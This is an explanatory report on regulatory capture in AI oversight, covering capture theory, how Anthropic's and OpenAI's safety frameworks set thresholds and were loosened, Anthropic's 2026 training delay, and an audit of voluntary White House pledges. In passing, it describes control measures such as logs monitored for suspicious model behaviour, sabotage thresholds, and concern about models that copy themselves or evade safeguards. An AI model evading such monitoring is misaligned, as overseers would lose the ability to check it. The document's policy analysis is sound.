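# Regulatory capture in AI oversight: safety frameworks, pledges, testimony and the power of leading AI developers

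## What regulatory capture means and how to recognise it

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and banks. It now comes up constantly in arguments about artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, take part in nearly every stage of their own oversight.

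Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, is a convenient example. It wrote its own safety framework, which names dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards the company will apply. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has testified before the US Senate on how to regulate AI. The company has sold its models to the Department of Defense. It also pays for political campaigning. In July Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, bringing the total to $40 million, on the condition that none of the money be used to influence the election of any candidate. Axios (2026) reported that Public First Action has ties to three super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Amodei personally gave a further $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation, Baeza Garcia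 (2026) reported. The government that Anthropic sells to and lobbies also regulates it. According to Baeza Garcia, the United States put export controls on two of its models, Mythos and Fable, and lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards.

Other developers hold similar sets of roles, and the sums involved are large. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers and a small circle of executives and investors gave more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections to industry-affiliated super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. The Center regards this as an attempt to buy policy. A defender of the companies would answer that governments know little about frontier models and that somebody has to explain them. The export controls fit neither account well, because there the state was imposing its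 will on the company. A list of roles is not enough to decide which reading is right in a given case. That requires a definition of capture strict enough to exclude some cases.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

The suspicion that regulators come to serve the industries they oversee dates back at least to the 19th century. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further towards the railways' view as it grew older. It would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof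 of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out a theory of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), though he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it then works mainly for their benefit. His argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which even its most influential citizens lack. An industry can try to use that power to get four things: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitutes for its product or help complements to it, and price-fixing.

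Stigler explains that industries often forgo cash subsidies because new firms would enter to collect them, forcing existing firms to share the money. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, but by his figures refiners would have been equally satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash if they could have kept new firms from sharing it. Restricting entry avoids this problem. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines to start in the three decades since its creation in 1938. Voters tolerate such arrangements because they cannot vote on each one separately and instead elect representatives who have wide discretion.

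Stigler's worked example was trucking. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and the railways, which were losing short-haul freight to them, had good reason to want the limits low. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 7,000 pounds of payload if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one. For the country as a whole Stigler fitted this equation:

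weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (percentage of highways with a good surface)

Farmers wanted heavy trucks, railways feared trucks less where hauls were long, and good roads could bear more weight, so the coefficients b, c and d should all be positive, and they were. The equation accounted for about half of the variation among 48 states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks, the coefficient on road quality was not statistically significant (t = 1.15), although Stigler wrote that all three variables were significant.

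The equation shows that the limits tracked the interests of farmers and railways, but not whether the railways caused the limits. In the better-fitting version, the state of the roads, which represents the public's interest, also helped explain them. Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object that this makes capture too easy to find. They cite the economist Roger Noll's point that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Even a friendly retrospective in ProMarket, published for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's paper, listed overclaiming first among the paper's five main weaknesses.

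The theory still has followers in AI policy. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that a badly designed technology law concentrates its benefits on a few incumbents and spreads its costs over everyone else, so companies such as Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather rely mainly on general law on fraud, contract and liability for harm.

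### Weak rules, absent rules and a shared outlook

Dickinson's remedy of fewer special rules makes sense if capture means unwanted regulation. Later scholars saw that an industry can benefit just as much from weak or missing rules. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get regulation written, applied or enforced less strictly than the statute or the public interest requires. Regulation can also weaken when an agency leaves its powers unused, when banks choose the legal form that gives them the most lenient supervisor, or when federal authorities override state law. This override, which lawyers call pre-emption, usually comes from a federal statute that bars US states from making or enforcing their own rules. But in the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal bank regulators used their own rulings to free national banks and savings institutions from state mortgage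 laws. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it.

Research also identified more channels of capture. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, surveyed models in which officials move between agency and industry through a "revolving door", firms lobby by supplying information, and firms apply coercive pressure.

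With corrosive capture in the picture, "abolish the rule" stops being the natural response, and it becomes important to know how much damage the influence has done. Moss and Carpenter offer a simple way to put it. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes and η the smallest net benefit that makes a regulation worth having. The regulation is worth having without capture if B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong when it reverses that verdict:

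B − K − C < η

Capture is weak when the public gets less from regulation than it should, but more than it would get with no regulation. With B at 10, K at 4 and η at zero, a loss of 3 to capture leaves the public better off by 3, so the capture is weak. A loss of 8 leaves the public worse off by 2, so the capture is strong. Strong capture justifies abolishing the regulation or, where the capture is corrosive, replacing it with something tougher. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare.

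Regulatory capture does not require corrupt officials. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asks why American bank regulators so regularly sided with banks before the crash of 2007–2009. In 2003 one of these regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received more than 2,700 letters on its plan to widen the federal override of state law. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept its core. Its staff may have believed that lighter regulation served the public. Kwak names three ways officials can come to hold such beliefs without being swayed by money or argument. They trust members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and adopt the views of people they know socially.

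The laboratory evidence for this is decent. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and the other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak's evidence from the agencies themselves is vivid but thinner. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. When staff of the new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank in 2010, an employee of a different bank regulator told a bank executive "No, I'm one of you" after the executive mistook them for a member of the bureau.

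Kwak concedes that usually nobody can prove that shared culture decided a policy, because a belief always has several possible causes. Carpenter and Moss make no allowance for this difficulty, and count a climate of opinion friendly to firms as capture only if the firms set out to create it for their own benefit and it harmed the public.

### Four questions to ask of any case

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful definition of capture for AI. Capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers, exerted through particular mechanisms, causes a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. Under this definition, a company has not captured policy if it lobbies successfully for a good law or profits from a bad law it did not influence. Carpenter and Moss would also require proof that the industry intended the result, and they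 accept that this standard will miss some real cases.

The term is often used more loosely. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes research that found 27 patterns of "corporate capture" in news coverage of major AI events. Such a catalogue helps to spot attempts at influence, but a researcher still has to find out whether an attempt changed a policy for the worse.

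The two-part definition turns into four questions:

- What was the outcome?
- Whose interest did it serve?
- Through which channel did influence run?
- What would have happened otherwise?

Wei and colleagues count three kinds of outcome: the content of a policy (including the lack of one), its enforcement, and the government structures behind it, such as an agency without enough money to do its job. Donations and private meetings are not outcomes.

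Deciding whose interest an outcome served is harder, because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Carpenter and Moss ask only that anyone who alleges capture state a view of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one such standard, the purposes written into statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This standard works well for lax enforcement but badly for missing legislation, where there is no statute to measure against. Kwak cautions that a policy that ended in disaster may have been a reasonable bet given what officials knew at the time.

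Companies can influence officials directly, through lobbying, testimony, campaign money, job offers or control of information. They can also influence them indirectly, through academics, journalists, auditors and the bodies that set technical standards. "Capture" refers only to influence that runs from industry to government. Influence can also run the other way, and Stigler began by calling the state a potential resource or threat to every industry. When a company gives way to an official's threat, something may have gone badly wrong, but it is not capture because the government influenced the company.

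Writers on capture most often skip the last question, which is what would have happened without the influence. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which licensed American broadcasters, declined to open more of the spectrum to new stations. The decision protected existing broadcasters, and for decades scholars treated it as a textbook case of capture. The historical study that Moss and Carpenter summarise found no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper pressure. It also found that listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision, so the commission would very likely have made it anyway.

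Whether an outcome suggests capture also depends on what it is compared with. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues, in work that Moss and Carpenter describe, that in complicated fields even a public-spirited regulator depends on firms for information, and firms can use that dependence. The result may favour industry and still be better than the available alternatives, which are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. Reiss (2014) goes further and would stop using the word "capture" for close relations between agency and industry. She argues that firms know things nobody else knows and share them more readily with a friendly regulator, and that the label hides this benefit by condemning the relationship from the start. Her argument is a good reason not to treat closeness as proof of capture, but a weaker reason to give up the word, since the two-part definition already does not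 count helpful closeness as capture.

An invented case shows how to apply these questions. Suppose a statute requires an agency to make AI developers report serious accidents. The agency's engineers draft a rule that covers accidents both in testing and after release, because most of the accidents they know of happened in testing. Lobbyists for the largest developer meet the head of the agency and supply a paragraph that exempts testing. The head copies it into the final rule over the engineers' written objection and records no other reason for the change. The outcome is a narrower rule that defeats part of the statute's purpose and spares developers cost and embarrassment. The lobbyists influenced the rule through a meeting and the text they supplied, and the engineers' draft is good evidence of what the agency would otherwise have issued. This is capture, though it is weak capture if the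 remaining reports are still worth more than they cost.

Now suppose the same agency orders developers to protect their trained model files from theft. The largest developer lobbied hard for the order. It already complies, and it gains when smaller companies have to buy their own protection, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs. But the agency's staff had proposed an identical order after a real theft, a year before the lobbying began, and most of the smaller companies supported it. After the order, thefts fall, and the savings exceed the cost of compliance. The largest developer had influence and benefited from the order, but this is not regulatory capture, because the public also gained and the agency would have issued the order without the lobbying.

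### Why pledges and growing power might go together

The questions are hardest to answer for pledges. A pledge is a promise to a government or the public that a company can break without legal penalty. Frontier developers have made many pledges, and their power has grown over the same years. Consolidation of power means growth in a few developers' share of capital, computing power, government business and influence over rules. These shares can move in different directions, so a company may raise record sums in the same month that it loses a government contract. Consolidation is also distinct from capture, because a developer can gain power by building better models, and a captured rule can enrich a whole industry without concentrating it.

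One explanation of the coincidence is that pledges help companies gain power. Olney reasoned the same way about the railway commission. A pledge answers a public demand, requires little of the company and reduces the pressure on legislators to pass a law, an effect called forestalling. If this explanation is right, we should expect companies to make pledges when legislation looks likely, let them become vague once the threat has passed, and lobby against laws that would make them compulsory. We should also expect legislators to cite the pledges as a reason to wait, and developers that pledge to gain influence or government business that equally capable developers without pledges do not.

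Technical leadership may instead produce both the pledges and the power. The company with the best models attracts investors and government buyers because of those models. It also faces the most questions about danger and knows the most about the answers, so it makes the promises. If this explanation is right, developers should make new pledges when a new model can do something alarming, regardless of what legislators are doing. Equally capable developers should gain power at about the same rate whether or not they make pledges. A developer that falls behind technically should lose influence with government however good its promises are, and a government that hires its own experts should come to depend less on all developers.

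The remaining explanation is that pledges restrain companies, but weakly. A developer delays a release, pays for safeguards or turns down a customer because it said it would, but the forces driving its growth are much stronger. If so, developers should make sacrifices that match the wording of their pledges and that comparable developers without those pledges do not make. Restraint should hold best where outsiders can check it and where keeping the promise requires little sacrifice, and it should weaken when a rival pulls ahead.

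More than one of these could be true at once. A promise to publish test results might restrain a company a little and also persuade a legislature to wait. The best evidence comes from moments when a pledge becomes hard to keep, and from comparisons between developers of similar ability that have and have not pledged. Such comparisons are scarce because there are few frontier developers and most have made some kind of pledge.

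## How safety frameworks work and who can change them

Safety frameworks are the most detailed pledges that frontier developers have made. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In each, the company promises to put certain protections in place before going further if a model becomes able to do a particular dangerous thing. The company itself picks the danger, runs the tests and judges the results, and it can rewrite the condition.

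### From threshold to publication

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and sets four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage where people rely on them heavily, and one concerns automating research. In November Anthropic reported that it had met the research threshold, so that threshold is the best example of how the process works.

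A company could reach this threshold in either of two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI progress to reach twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, with automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly explaining much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

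The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose these definitions, and the board approves them. Outsiders have no vote, though Anthropic clarified the research threshold in April 2026 after readers pointed out an ambiguity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace level, because it wants the threshold to detect progress that feeds on itself. The reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic chose this narrower reading of its own threshold four months before reporting that it had reached the threshold.

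Anthropic's own experts assess the models and draft a Risk Report. Since October 2024, the policy has not fixed the tests in advance, and staff build a case from whatever evidence they think relevant. Anthropic says this is because the best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

The evidence on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research was very close. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed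 the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), who had colleagues on the METR project but saw only the public evidence, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed it. No measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the outcome depended on who had the authority to decide.

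Under the policy, only Anthropic has that authority. On 10 November it reported in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy reasonably allows a finding based on expectation, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them and a company that waited for them would decide too late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast without seeing it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

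Meeting the threshold does not stop development. It commits Anthropic to a programme of work:

- research into unusually strong security;
- logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- systematic assessments of how its models behave and what they tend to do;
- internal testers who are better at getting round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try.

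Anthropic lists tougher standards separately, as recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under these recommendations, a developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause catastrophe. It should also have controls that its chief executive would struggle to bypass.

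The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they send the report and the staff's criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

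Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report every three to six months, not with every release. If it decides that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report. Anthropic has to show it to an outside reviewer only if the Trust asks, or if the public version is heavily redacted and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold.

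The November finding left it unclear whether any model now counts as "highly capable" under that last rule. Anthropic said its overall progress had met the threshold, but a day earlier it had written that it did not believe its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had done so. The policy leaves such questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### What happens when a competitor moves first

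OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives its chief executive similar power. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
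| Who approves amendments | The board, after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, on the advice of the same group |
| Weaker safeguards if a competitor moves first | No direct clause, but the company may cite competitors' risks as a reason to go ahead | Yes, on stated conditions |
| Promise to pause | In two situations that depend on competitors | No release of "High" capability models without sufficient safeguards; a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |

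OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) connects this allowance to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. These conditions are better than none, and outsiders would at least learn from the announcement that standards had fallen, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

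Google DeepMind wrote a broader condition into its framework in February 2025, saying it might not follow the framework's protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures are as good.

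These promises do not cover cases where a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the usual situation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", in an essay quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. So the company has promised to wait mainly where it would lose little ground by doing so. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this is a stated intention rather than a promise.

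### How the promises changed

Anthropic's original promise had no such conditions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept that promise but loosened many of the rules around it. Previously, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help had triggered stricter protections. Now it triggered only more testing and faster preparation of those protections. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In the same update, it disclosed that its latest evaluations had been three days late under the old rule.

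Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it finished building models at the level below. On 14 May it stopped requiring its third level of security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing models. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round its safeguards. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level.

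Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic removed that commitment when it completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals instead, which under the current wording "are not hard commitments but rather public goals". Its Risk Reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. In April Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company already is.

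Some of the revisions made the policy stronger. The February rewrite introduced the Risk Reports, and a revision in late April let the Trust demand an outside review and approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic has also done some work because of the softer goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become better than its outside bounty hunters at finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. By its own assessment, it achieved this in October 2026.

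In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) allowed the release only of models whose risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version allows the release of models with "High" capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Whether this lowers the bar depends on how strictly OpenAI reads "sufficiently", because the old score measured the risk left after safeguards and the new one measures what the model can do before them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new requirements as stronger.

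Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework. Some praised its clearer risk categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also called the new structure more sensible and welcomed its coverage of misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that safeguards work.

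OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could talk people into almost anything, because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with part of this risk but said this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking it.

### Can a company bind itself?

Anthropic gives two reasons for dropping its unconditional promise. It has learned more about the risks, and now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It also sees no benefit in pausing alone. It argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

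Critics can reply that a promise does not bind a company that can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. In 2023 a promise to pause demanded very little, because no model was near the thresholds. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold then in force. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The timing fits the critics' account well, but it also fits Anthropic's, since a company learns what a rule requires as it gets close to having to obey it.

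The argument about pausing alone is a good reason to avoid an unconditional promise, but it doesn't justify making the company the sole judge of whether its conditions hold. An outside body could decide whether Anthropic had a significant lead, or whether a rival's safeguards were as weak as OpenAI claimed, and both companies would still be protected against reckless competitors.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar division of labour. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but that their incentives do not match the public interest. Under its proposal, the law would at first require broad safety principles, developers would have some freedom in how to meet them, and regulators and third parties would watch closely. Anthropic itself writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if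 third parties judged developers' safety arguments.

Amodei relies more on reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's recollection, but the mechanism is believable because frontier developers compete hard for researchers.

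A company can also damage its reputation by backing away from its promises. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its November share sale, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some of these critics argued that Anthropic had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself, so their anger was about more than the wording of a policy.

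### Boards, trustees and staff

A board could stop executives from weakening a company's safety framework. Anthropic's board approves every amendment and has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Trust cannot veto changes. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. A notice period, or a rule that amendments apply only to models whose training has not yet begun, would make it harder for a company to change a commitment just as it was about to apply.

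The Trust has less power than its name suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale documents as letting the founders largely run Anthropic through a special class of share and, together with employees, overrule the Trust. The Trust would take control once enough founders had left. Even then, Mowshowitz considers it a good body for governing a company but not for AI safety. Under the framework, the Trust can call for an outside review and veto a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but the policy does not make the Trust responsible for deciding when a report relies on marginal risk heavily enough to need its approval.

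At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and a safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this oversight part of the terms of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, so the committee's authority does not depend only on a document that the company's executives can amend.

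Employees know things that no outsider does. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and choose who receives the report. The board gets quarterly updates, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go directly to a director. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

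However, these channels are for reporting breaches, so they don't cover someone who thinks the policy itself has become too weak. That person can criticise a draft Risk Report, and the board and the Trust will receive the criticism. The other option is to leave. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

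### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to protect its model files from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a broader pause, covering the general release of new advanced models.

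This is a clear case of a frontier developer slowing down and giving safety as the reason. Accounts of the decision do not attribute it to the board, the Trust or a staff complaint. Amodei described it as proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. The framework may have played a part. The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic reported meeting the research threshold, which requires work on security and alignment, among other subjects. But the threshold did not require a delay, and Amodei did not say that the policy required this one.

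The delay also weakens the claim that a company gains nothing by pausing alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to do lasting damage. A long or open-ended pause might do the company far more damage, and Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

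Anthropic is more cautious about restraint that would recur with every major model. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor, but for now the company will try 14 days. Anthropic will extend the current delay if it is not satisfied with its own progress by January.

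## Whether AI companies have kept their pledges

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 was one decision by one company. Finding out whether AI companies usually keep their promises requires checking many of them against the same list. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first thorough attempt to do this.

In 2023, the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight pledges on safety, security and public trust. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept them.

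### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

The pledges do not define what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. Two of the researchers separately judged all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (76%) and settled the rest with their co-authors.

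On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

| Pledge | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
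| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and educate people about it | 3 | 35% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from insiders.

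Palantir probably does not belong on that list. In their detailed scores, Wang and colleagues give it full marks for this pledge because, as far as they know, it does not develop frontier models. With that score, the average would be 23%, and ten companies would have zero. Without Palantir, the average for the other 15 is 18%, so the finding holds either way.

Automatic points have a larger effect on the scores for the pledge on labelling AI content. Eight of the companies made no audio or image models, but each still received all four points. Those 32 points are an eighth of all the points the companies earned. Excluding them and Palantir's three points, the companies met about half of the indicators that applied to them.

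### How one pledge becomes four indicators

Wang and colleagues had to decide much for themselves when turning the pledges into indicators. In the seventh pledge, for example, companies promise in general terms to empower their trust and safety teams, do more research on AI safety, improve privacy, protect children and deal with the risks that AI creates. The researchers made one indicator for each of the first four items and none for the last.

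They then had to decide what "empowering" a team means, and gave the point only to companies that named a trust and safety team and published evidence that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team, but it had set up a Safety and Security Committee and might have passed if the question had been slightly different.

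The standard for protecting children was much lower. Meta earned the point by working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. They came to doubt whether pledges this general mean much.

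The overall score also gives more weight to pledges with more indicators. Public reporting, which has seven, counts three and a half times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, which have two. Weighting all eight pledges equally lowers the average to 49%.

### What the scores measure

A "no" means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Of the eight pledges, only the one on public reporting requires companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything and still score badly. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about security in particular, because a detailed description of their defences would help thieves. But at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

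A "yes" does not show that a company changed anything. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. All 16 also earned a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested AI models at the time.

The differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum may have helped its members, since it publishes guidance on carrying out safety commitments. Membership also earned points directly, because Wang and colleagues counted it as evidence of sharing information about risks. But this affected only two indicators, so it can explain at most 7 points of the 34-point gap.

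Company size and earlier practices are more likely explanations for most of the gap. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have more money for safety work than most of the others and more reason to test for dangerous capabilities. They and Inflection were also the first companies to sign, in July. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July signatories' existing practices fitted the pledges better than the September group's did. Inflection, which did not belong to the Forum, scored only 37%, below the September group's average of 45%. It is only one company, but its score does not support the idea that signing early made the difference.

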